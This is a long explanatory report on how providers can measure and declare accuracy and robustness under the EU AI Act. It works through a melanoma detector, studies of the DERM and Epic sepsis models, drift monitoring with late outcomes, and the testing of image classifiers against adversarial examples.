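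This matters because Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider could write "95% for all patients, 95% for patients with dark skin". Both figures would be correct, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the tests had shown equal performance. Group figures need an interval or the raw counts beside them.

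The duty towards deployers is weaker. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". An authority that inspects the documentation may therefore see a performance gap that the dermatologist using the system does not know about. It is hard to think of a case where hiding a known gap from the dermatologist would be appropriate.

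A provider might go further and require the lower end of the interval to reach 90% in every group. No model can pass with 20 melanomas in a group, because finding all 20 gives a lower end of only 84%. A group needs at least 35 melanomas, and with exactly 35 the model must find them all. At one melanoma per 500 moles, that means photographing about 17,500 moles from that group. Adding melanomas from hospital archives is quicker, because sensitivity depends only on the melanomas. But archived cancers may be more advanced and easier to recognise than those a family doctor sees.

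Article 10 requires test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives each part of the data the same proportions of, say, men and women. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right shares of women and of dark-skinned patients but almost no dark-skinned women. They also recommend considering a split by patient instead of by image. If one photograph of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the test doesn't measure how the model performs on new patients.

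A confidence interval can mislead if the test set differs from the data the model will be used on. Bootstrapping, the most common way to compute these intervals in machine learning, draws many new test sets at random from the existing one and records how much the result varies, so it cannot show how the model performs on patients who were never in the data. A model tested only on photographs from one expensive camera may have a narrow interval and still perform badly on photographs from a cheap one.

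### A detector in an English hospital

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months in which a dermatology department in north-west England used an AI system called DERM. The AI Act does not apply there, but the study shows how the choices above affect the results of a real product. From November 2024 the system assessed 1,230 lesions that family doctors had referred as possible skin cancers, including types other than melanoma. The researchers compared its results with dermatologists' assessments and laboratory examination of the tissue.

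Among 353 lesions with laboratory results, the two compared as follows:

| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | 95.3% (90.5% to 98.1%) | 21% | 46.5% |
| Dermatologists | 88.5% (82.3% to 93.2%) | 61% | 62.1% |

The AI missed fewer cancers but raised far more false alarms. It was also poor at giving an exact diagnosis. In 318 biopsied lesions that no doctor had previously reviewed remotely, it was correct in 28.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists and 22.5% for the family doctors.

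Whether DERM is accurate enough therefore depends on its purpose. It looks good as a filter for deciding who needs an appointment, but when it suggests a diagnosis to a dermatologist, it is wrong more often than right. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that doctors will defer to it. They suggest that it display only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

The comparison has weaknesses. The dermatologists could see the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, so 88.5% is not their sensitivity without AI. The figures also cover only biopsied lesions. A cancer that both the AI and the dermatologist considered harmless would not appear, which inflates the sensitivity of both. The AI's specificity would probably be higher if the study had counted the benign lesions that doctors discharged without a biopsy.

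Doctors also reviewed 311 lesions for which the AI had suggested a diagnosis but had not sent the patient straight to the clinic. They discharged 231 and called in the other 80, of which 35 were biopsied. Four turned out to be cancers that the AI had classified as benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. Without the review, the hospital would have sent these patients home. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that the recent British decision to allow the AI to be used without human review may be premature. Four cancers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that removing the reviewers changes the service that "95% sensitivity" describes.

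Another 208 images, 17% of the total, were unsuitable for the AI. The hospital had also excluded some patients in advance, including children and people with ulcerated lesions or lesions under tattoos. A provider who reports sensitivity only for the remaining cases should say how many were excluded.

The study could not establish accuracy by ethnic group. Of the 1,230 lesions, 971 belonged to patients recorded as White British, 16 to Asian patients and 4 to African patients. Even if all four lesions from African patients had been cancers and the AI had found every one, the Wilson interval for sensitivity would run from 51% to 100%. Other research has the same gap. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that 96% of the participants in PROVE-AI, a prospective test of an open-source algorithm, were White. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*,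 an overview of published reviews, lists several that do not discuss skin tone.

### Where to set the threshold

Article 9 of the Act requires "probabilistic" thresholds without explaining the term, but a sensible reading is that the thresholds should take uncertainty into account. If the provider requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 90%, then a result of 190 out of 200 passes and 19 out of 20 fails, although both are 95%. It is harder to decide how the 90% minimum should be chosen.

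Many people would start by comparing the detector with the average doctor. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that collected cases from patients as they arrived at clinics. Dermatologists had an average sensitivity of 78.6% and specificity of 75.3%, compared with 80.9% and 75.6% for AI. The made-up detector with the low cut-off, at 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would beat the average dermatologist on both measures.

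The detector would have failed on specificity against an older average, from a 2008 review that put dermatologists at 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues explain that older studies often included more obvious melanomas and more straightforward benign lesions, while recent ones tend to include harder cases, so the difference does not necessarily mean that doctors have become worse. Nine of the 11 recent studies also covered only suspicious or pigmented lesions, so even the newer average may not hold for moles from the general population. A doctor's average is a fair threshold only if the doctors and the model assess the same lesions.

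The best doctor is no easier to define, so a provider who promises to match the best doctor has to specify the measure. Dermatologists' sensitivity ranged from 41.8% to 96.6% across the studies, but the group that reached 96.6% had a specificity of only 29.3%. That study exaggerated the false alarms, because it counted every benign lesion that a doctor wanted to remove as a wrong diagnosis of melanoma. Still, anyone can reach a high sensitivity by flagging nearly everything. On the 100,000 moles, a specificity of 29.3% would produce about 70,600 false alarms.

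Nor can a provider borrow the AI average for its own product. The sensitivity of the AI systems ranged from 16.4% to 100%.

Comparing the system with the existing procedure is more useful, because it takes the system's role into account. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else depends on a family doctor noticing something. A detector that replaces the yearly check should outperform dermatologists. One that supports the family doctor could be less accurate and still help. An app that people use at home may not replace any procedure, in which case the provider has to judge directly whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

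Low specificity can be tolerable in triage, where the system only decides who sees a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that DermaSensor, a device for family doctors that US regulators authorised in 2024, had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% to 32.5% in its main trial. The PROVE-AI researchers chose a cut-off in advance to aim for 95% sensitivity, and the algorithm achieved 96.8% with a specificity of 37.4%. If doctors biopsied every lesion it flagged, they would biopsy about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanomas, but the harm is much smaller if a flag only leads to a closer look.

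Triage also needs an upper limit on referrals. Suppose the local dermatologists can examine 6,000 of the 100,000 moles. The low cut-off would send them 20,150, so the provider or hospital would have to choose the high cut-off, which sends 5,160 and misses 20 more melanomas. The number of available appointments would then determine the cut-off, whatever value they placed on finding a cancer.

### A documented judgement or a fixed number

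Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work under the AI Act, and that providers should instead make the four choices deliberately and document their reasons. The best argument for this view is that the same model can be good enough for one role and dangerous in another. A single minimum for all melanoma detectors would be too low for one that replaces a dermatologist or needlessly high for one that supports a family doctor.

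A strict minimum accuracy could also favour models that nobody can interpret. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think-tank report, finds that models simple enough for people to follow are usually less accurate than the best opaque ones, especially on complex inputs such as video and text. Some researchers dispute that this trade-off exists in general. Where it exists, a doctor who can see why an interpretable model is wrong may catch errors that they would miss with a slightly more accurate opaque one.

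Others want fixed numbers. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, counts the lack of an absolute acceptance threshold as a gap. It does not accept "better than baseline" or a threshold that covers only the model. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide on accuracy from Spain's AI supervisory agency, likewise expects systems to keep to minimum levels or metrics set in advance. The strongest reason for this is that a provider who decides after seeing the results can justify almost anything. If the detector finds only 85% of melanomas, for example, the provider can then claim that false alarms are the more serious problem.

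These positions conflict less than they seem to. Both *ComplianceAtlas* and the Spanish guide call for thresholds set by the provider, which Article 9 already requires. The provider must therefore turn its documented judgement into a number and record it before the test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues rightly reject a single number for everybody.

But their solution relies on someone checking the reasons. A notified body will check them for most melanoma detectors. For a CV sorter, the provider can set a low threshold, write a plausible justification and pass its own test. Minimum accuracy levels for particular roles would help there. CERRE recommends guidelines and standards for individual risk domains, mainly for transparency, and suggests its principles could inform other requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European accuracy standard, which is still in development,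 to prescribe procedures and let providers set the levels.

### What a usable declaration would contain

The European Commission's *Recital 74* page urges providers to communicate expected performance clearly and without "misleading statements". Article 13 adds the circumstances that could affect it. "99.8% accurate" would fail on both counts. For the made-up detector with the low cut-off, a useful declaration might read:

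> The system helps family doctors decide which moles in adults to refer to a dermatologist. It does not replace a dermatologist's examination. The provider tested version 2.1, including the camera and image checks, on 100,000 moles from the general population. None of the patients appeared in the training data. The system found 190 of 200 melanomas (95%; 95% interval 91–97%). Before the test, the provider had required the lower end of that interval to be at least 90%. The system also flagged 19,960 of 99,800 benign moles (20%), so about 9 of every 1,000 moles it flags are melanomas. In patients with dark skin, it found 19 of 20 melanomas (95% interval 76–99%), but 20 cases are too few to show that it works equally well for them. Doctors should not use it on ulcerated lesions, scars or tattoos. Blurred images and other cameras may lower its accuracy. If it cannot assess an image, the doctor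 should refer the patient as usual.

The raw counts are worth including alongside the percentages, though the percentages are easier to read. Two reviews give different sensitivities for dermatologists with AI support in the same 2023 trial. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report 91.9%, while *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports 100%. Both give a specificity of 83.7%. A reader could see where the difference came from if the number of melanomas found and missed appeared next to each percentage.

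A precise declaration also commits the provider, since an authority can repeat the test and a deployer can notice when performance declines. EU AI Regulation Decoded warns that declaring "high accuracy" is no safer for the provider, because that promise has no limit. It recommends declaring only metrics that the provider can measure again on a schedule. Sensitivity is hard to measure again because somebody has to find out later which of the moles the system cleared were melanomas.

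### Accuracy under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, also has an accuracy principle, but it applies to personal data, not to a system's performance. Under Article 5(1)(d), organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A photograph filed under the wrong patient's name breaches this principle however good the model is, while a model that misses half of all melanomas can run on accurate records. The two laws come closest to overlapping when the clinic stores the model's output, which is also personal data. If a mole proves to be cancerous, the entry "model estimate: 12% chance of melanoma" arguably remains accurate because it correctly records an estimate. The entry "no melanoma" would be wrong, and the patient could demand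 a correction even if the model met every threshold its provider had set.

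## A hospital sepsis model: keeping performance up after release

A declaration of accuracy describes how a model performed on one set of patients. Article 15 requires the system to keep performing consistently throughout its lifecycle, including in hospitals and seasons not covered by its testing. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, shows how hard that is. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment can save lives.

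Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the small credit model but with more inputs. It computed a risk score for every patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital's software sent an alert when the score passed a threshold.

The hospitals in this case are American, so this is a hypothetical application of the AI Act to a European hospital using such a model. In the EU, the model would very probably be a medical device and therefore high-risk through Annex I. It might also count as an emergency triage system, which Annex III lists. Under Article 43(3), as amended in 2026, a system covered by both annexes follows the assessment procedure in its product law.

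### The Michigan test and what followed

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning that people other than the developer tested it on patients from elsewhere. The test covered 38,455 stays at the researchers' own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Most of the patients with sepsis it identified were already getting antibiotics in time. The other 183 were not, so there were about 38 alerts for every patient whom an alert might have helped.

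Differences between patients explain only part of the model's lower accuracy. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, also points to how Epic defined a correct answer. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, which is of little use to them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

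Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the findings on two grounds: the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model to the hospital. The threshold cannot explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, and at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, because results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

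In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The study compared the sites by the score threshold at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases in each.

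| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second scored higher at every site. All four sites had retrained the model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from local data rather than the new design. Local testing still mattered after the retraining, because Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

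Better versions do not replace old ones automatically. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### How the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained or tested on. In a hospital, it can come from the patients, the equipment or the disease.

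A hospital's mix of patients can change, for example when it opens a transplant unit. Many of the new patients have abnormal blood values without having sepsis, and the model may not have learned to distinguish them from patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues found weaker results at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where patients were more complex and sepsis often began later in the stay.

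Equipment can change a model's inputs even when the patients stay the same. Nolte and colleagues mention a new X-ray machine that presents images differently. For a sepsis model, the cause might be a blood analyser that reads lactate 0.5 units too high. If the model is a logistic regression that adds 0.8 to its score *z* for each unit of lactate, the error adds 0.4, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets an estimate of 14%. With an alert threshold of 12%, the hospital would start getting alerts for patients who would previously have fallen below it.

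The rate of sepsis can change too. If sepsis becomes rarer, precision falls, just as it does when a melanoma detector moves from a specialist clinic to the general population. Nurses would see more false alarms per real case, even though the model scores each patient as before.

In a feedback loop, the model causes the shift. Nolte and colleagues give the example of film recommendations, which change viewers' tastes and so the data behind the next recommendations. The loop is easy to see in a system that keeps learning after release, but a fixed model can cause one too.

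Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and a fixed model warns about 60 of them. Doctors act on the warnings, and 20 of the 60 recover before they meet the definition of sepsis. The records show 80 cases, of which the model found 40, so its measured sensitivity is 50% instead of 60%. The 20 patients who recovered count as false alarms. If the provider retrains the model on these records, the model will learn that the warning signs in those 20 patients were harmless.

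Alerts can also make sensitivity look higher than it is. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a body fluid culture. An alert can prompt those orders. If it does so for 10 patients who have no infection but whose organs are failing for another reason, they count as sepsis cases that the model predicted. With 110 recorded cases and 70 hits, sensitivity appears to be 64%.

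Wong and colleagues recognise this risk. They found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the second version arrived, and doctors at all four sites had already been receiving alerts from the first. The switch is therefore unlikely to have distorted the results much. The stable rates are weaker evidence about the effect of alerts in general, because the earlier rates came from hospitals that already had them.

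Article 15(4) mentions feedback loops only for systems that "continue to learn" after release, which excludes a fixed sepsis model. But the same paragraph also requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies that arise from a system's interaction with people, which describes the 20 vanished cases well. A provider who plans to retrain a fixed model on hospital records should therefore treat the feedback loop as covered.

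### Measuring robustness to shift

The simplest measure is the gap between performance on the original test data and on shifted data. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a model that detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then compared its AUROC on other images from that hospital with its AUROC on American images. Other measures are performance in the group where the model does worst and variation in performance over time.

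They can favour different models. Suppose a hospital compares three sepsis models, each set to give the same rate of false alarms. The hospital has 1,000 past sepsis cases, of which 900 came through the emergency department and 100 followed surgery. The table shows the share of cases each model finds.

| Model | Developer's hospital | New hospital | Gap | Emergency cases | Surgical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
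| A | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 84% | 44% |
| B | 71% | 70% | 1 point | 71% | 61% |
| C | 82% | 76% | 6 points | 77% | 70% |

Model B has the smallest gap, model A finds the most cases in the new hospital, and model C does best in its worst group, so a provider could call any of them the most robust. B is the hardest to defend, because C finds more cases in both groups and B's gap is small only because it performed poorly to begin with. Choosing between A and C involves a trade-off, since C finds 26 more surgical cases but misses 63 more emergency cases. A hospital whose surgeons already watch closely for infection might reasonably choose A.

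A model's overall accuracy can differ widely from its accuracy for a particular group of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in the north-eastern US. The overall AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research. It was 0.92 for patients whom the emergency department sent home and 0.75 for those it admitted. The patients sent home made up two-thirds of all encounters. If one of these hospitals sent its minor cases to a walk-in clinic, its overall AUROC would probably fall without any change in the model.

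Worst-group figures need a minimum number of cases, though. Under another definition, the lowest AUROC in the study was 0.04, for women admitted from the obstetric unit, but that group had only one sepsis case. The published 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.05 does not reflect how unreliable an estimate based on one case is.

The choice of metric also changed the ranking of the three sepsis definitions that Dutta and colleagues compared. By AUROC, the model did best on the definition behind US hospital quality reporting (0.94), followed by Sepsis-3 (0.89) and a public health definition (0.85). By AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, it did best on Sepsis-3 (0.24), followed by the quality-reporting definition (0.16) and the public health definition (0.11). The main reason is that AUPRC depends on how common the condition is. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC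 equal to the disease rate, and Sepsis-3 counted 2.9% of encounters as sepsis, compared with 1.2% for the quality-reporting definition. The model's AUPRC was about 13 times that of random guessing on the quality-reporting definition, but only 8 times on Sepsis-3. A hospital that tracks only AUPRC may therefore get a drift alarm just because fewer patients have sepsis.

Variation over time is the measure closest to the word "consistently" in Article 15. Dutta and colleagues calculated both metrics for every week from 17 March to 31 August 2024 and detected no drift. Their study was unusually well controlled. Clinicians could not see the scores, so the model could not influence its own results, and nobody changed its parameters. But the 24 weeks missed most of the winter respiratory infection season, when the model's patients probably change most.

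Some of the monthly variation in a model's sensitivity, the share of cases it finds, is due to chance. If a model finds a share *p* of *n* cases, the measured share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The Michigan hospital had about 240 sepsis cases a month, and the first version of the model found 33% of them. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so monthly results between about 27% and 39% are consistent with a stable model. A provider therefore can't reliably promise that this model's sensitivity will stay within two points of the same value every month in a hospital of that size.

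### Maintenance when the outcomes arrive late

A hospital knows a model's inputs and scores immediately, but it may not know for weeks whether a patient had sepsis. For example, a European hospital might have 100 sepsis cases a month and use a model with a declared sensitivity of 80%.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. Logs useful for detecting drift include the inputs, score, threshold and model version, and whether anybody saw the alert. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for this purpose, because a hospital that deletes its logs after six months cannot compare this January with last January. Storing health data for longer needs a justification under data protection law, so the provider should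 settle the period in advance.

Input drift tests need no outcomes, so they can run every day. One common measure is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. It divides an input into ranges and compares the share of patients in each range at release, *p*, with the share now, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*).

Suppose 40% of patients were under 50 at release, 35% were between 50 and 69, and 25% were 70 or over. Now the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. The population stability index is 0.029 + 0 + 0.034, or about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, although the oldest group's share has grown by two-fifths. If the model is weak on patients in that group, the shift is a problem despite the low index.

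The index can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new code for the same ward, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is still accurate either, because input tests can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to risk. If a new infection makes a mild fever much more dangerous, temperatures may look the same as before while the model underestimates the risk.

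The hospital next checks patient outcomes, but early records can make the model look more sensitive than it is. Suppose 60 of the month's 100 sepsis patients are already ill on arrival, and the model finds 54 of them. The other 40 fall ill during long stays, and it finds 26, so its true sensitivity is 80%. After a few weeks, the hospital has complete records for all 60 early cases but only 10 of the late ones. If the model found six or seven of those 10, its sensitivity would appear to be about 86%. The hospital should therefore wait until nearly all of a month's records are complete, or compare the partial records with equally incomplete ones from earlier months.

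Some sepsis cases are never recorded. Wong and colleagues point out that their definition leaves out patients whom doctors never tested and treated for infection. The only way to find such cases is to read the charts of patients without alerts, which is slow. If 3,000 patients a month trigger no alert and 20 of them have unrecorded sepsis, a random sample of 150 charts will contain one of the 20 on average.

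The provider then needs an alarm threshold. Suppose it investigates whenever the model finds fewer than 72 of a month's 100 cases. With a true sensitivity of 80%, this happens by chance in about 2% of months, or once in four years. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the alarm goes off in about 62% of months, so the provider will usually know within two months. If sensitivity falls only to 75%, the alarm goes off in about one month in five, so detection takes five months on average, plus the wait for records. By then the model has missed at least 25 more patients than it would have at 80%. A higher threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Input tests involve the same trade-off. A hospital that checks 50 inputs every week at the usual 5% significance level will get two or three alarms a week even when nothing has changed.

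Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system according to the instructions for use and to inform the provider where relevant. The provider has the expertise to interpret the outcomes but depends on the hospital to report them, so the instructions should specify which figures the hospital sends and when.

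If the alarm is real, the hospital needs a fallback, such as an older version of the model, a simple checklist or screening by nurses, though each has drawbacks. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, but they kept the first version running in the background after the switch. That would have given the hospitals a weaker but familiar substitute. Patients whom the model cannot score need a fallback from the start. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients at the four sites met the definition of sepsis within that hour without a blood count.

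Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Turning off the alerts is often the quickest way to meet both duties, as long as something replaces them.

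### Retraining and reporting

Retraining can correct drift, but the retrained model has not been used before. A careful provider tests it on recent patients who were not in the new training data, compares its performance with the old version's for each patient group, and runs it for a while without showing its alerts to staff. The provider also checks whether the old model's alerts influenced the new training records.

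Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The article expressly exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn. It does not mention fixed models that the provider retrains once a year, but these should get the same treatment because the definition excludes planned changes. The provider could state in its original documentation that it will retrain the model every January with the same inputs and model type, and release the new version only if sensitivity stays above a set minimum in every group. Adding a new blood test as an input, or extending the model to children, would fall outside this plan.

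The same test helps determine when the grace period ends for products already on the market. It ends when their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 of the original Act equates such a change with a substantial modification. Unplanned retraining that affects compliance could therefore bring an old sepsis model under Article 15.

Local retraining is a further problem because it turns one product into a different model at every hospital. If the provider planned and assessed the retraining procedure, it remains responsible for the results. If a hospital retrains the model on its own and the change is substantial, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider. The 2026 amendment makes the hospital's position somewhat easier by requiring the original provider to give it the technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

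Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and within 10 if somebody has died. A missed case of sepsis is difficult to classify. A model with a declared sensitivity of 80% will miss one in five patients with sepsis even when it works as described, so it would be odd to call each miss a malfunction. Ten misses in a week after a software update would look more like one. For medical devices, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, and the maker reports deaths and injuries under device law.

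The 2026 amendment changed Article 72 but left Articles 12, 20, 26, 43(4) and 73 as they were. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring plans and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This suits hospitals with unusual patients, but it will make plans harder to compare. The power to relax duties for Annex I products also covers Articles 17 to 25, so the Commission could limit the corrective duty in Article 20 where device law protects patients equally well. It cannot use that power on Articles 26, 72 or 73.

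### Separate standards or a common yardstick

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot specify how a provider should test robustness, because the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare the tuberculosis model with one that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. Both are neural networks that detect disease in images, and both teams measured AUROC before and after a disturbance, but one team tested a change of population and the other tested deliberate attacks. Neither test would reveal much about a sepsis model whose main problems are late blood counts and doctors' ordering habits.

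The existing work on standards supports their complaint. Tamponi and colleagues found that it deals almost exclusively with neural networks, and neither version of Epic's model is a neural network. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, plus standards for each field that list likely disturbances and suitable tests. They also propose an online repository of good practice, to which providers could add new methods as technology changes.

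The Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be clear enough to apply to specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They note that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies leaves more room for sector-specific rules.

Giving up a common measure has drawbacks. Every additional standard takes years to write, and the general ones are already late. Authorities would need experts in each field. Providers could also favour the tests on which their products do well, especially if they help to fill the repository. For sepsis, they could do this through their choice of definition. Using one model and one set of patients, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending only on how they defined sepsis.

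That last problem is also the best argument for a standard specific to sepsis. A general standard could require every provider to report the AUROC before and after a shift, but providers could still use three different definitions of sepsis. Wong and colleagues could compare four health systems because they used the same definition and sensitivity level for all of them. A sepsis standard could do the same and be stricter than a general one. A general standard would still be useful for setting the form of the report, which would include performance before and after the shift, results by group with the number of cases, and variation over time. An authority could then read the files on a sepsis model and a credit scorer in the same way, even though the tests behind them have little in common.

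## An image classifier under attack: measuring resistance to manipulated inputs

A sepsis model can lose accuracy by accident, but an attacker causes errors on purpose, and Article 15 treats resistance to such attacks as cybersecurity. Researchers have studied these attacks most closely on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They focus mainly on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. For example, an attacker might alter a photo of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", even though a person would still see a cat.

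### Why tiny changes can flip the answer

A model receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. A made-up classifier rescales these values to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score *z*. It turns *z* into a probability of "cat" with the same formula as the small credit model. One picture gets *z* = 0.4, so the probability is 60%.

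Now suppose every colour value changes by 8 steps, about 3% of the scale. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel out and *z* typically moves by about 0.02. If each value instead moves in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up and *z* falls by 0.96, which reduces the probability of "cat" to 36%. The effect is 55 times as large, even though each value changes by the same amount. A provider therefore learns very little about deliberate attacks from a test with random noise.

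Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but they also combine thousands of small influences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that adversarial examples for neural networks are easy to make, because the calculation is much like the one training programs already use.

### What a threat model fixes

A robustness score is meaningful only with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, what access they have and which changes they may make.

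In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's parameters. In a black-box test they don't, so they might prepare the attack on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target. Access can mean sending a digital file directly to the model, or only placing an object in front of a camera. It also includes how many attempts the attacker gets.

Researchers usually define the permitted change with a mathematical distance. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps. An ℓ2 limit restricts the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

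The two limits allow different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps produces an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, far above the common limit of 0.5. But that ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by 127 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit does not allow. Neither limit covers rotating the picture by a few degrees, because that changes many values by a lot.

### Robust accuracy and tests that were too weak

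Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For *n* test pictures *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, and a classifier *f*, it is

robust accuracy = (number of pictures for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ for every permitted change δ) / *n*.

Clean accuracy is the same share without any changes.

Testers can't try every possible change to a picture. If each of a small picture's 3,072 values can change by whole steps of up to 8 in either direction, the picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Testers instead run an attack that searches for a harmful change. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 300 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. The true figure can't be higher, because the attack has already succeeded on those 300 pictures, but it can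 be much lower, because a better attack might succeed on more of the remaining 600. An attack-based test therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A confidence interval does not solve this, because it accounts for the choice of test pictures but not for untried attacks.

Most attacks rely on the gradient, which describes how the output would change if each input value changed a little. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. The attack then fails, and the defence looks strong until somebody attacks it in another way. This has misled researchers many times. Talluri (2026) recounts in *Auto-ART* how one group broke seven defences with this flaw, all from a single 2018 conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In all but one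 case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Stronger attacks can produce lower scores, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest score found.

| Defence | AutoAttack score | Score under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |
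| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
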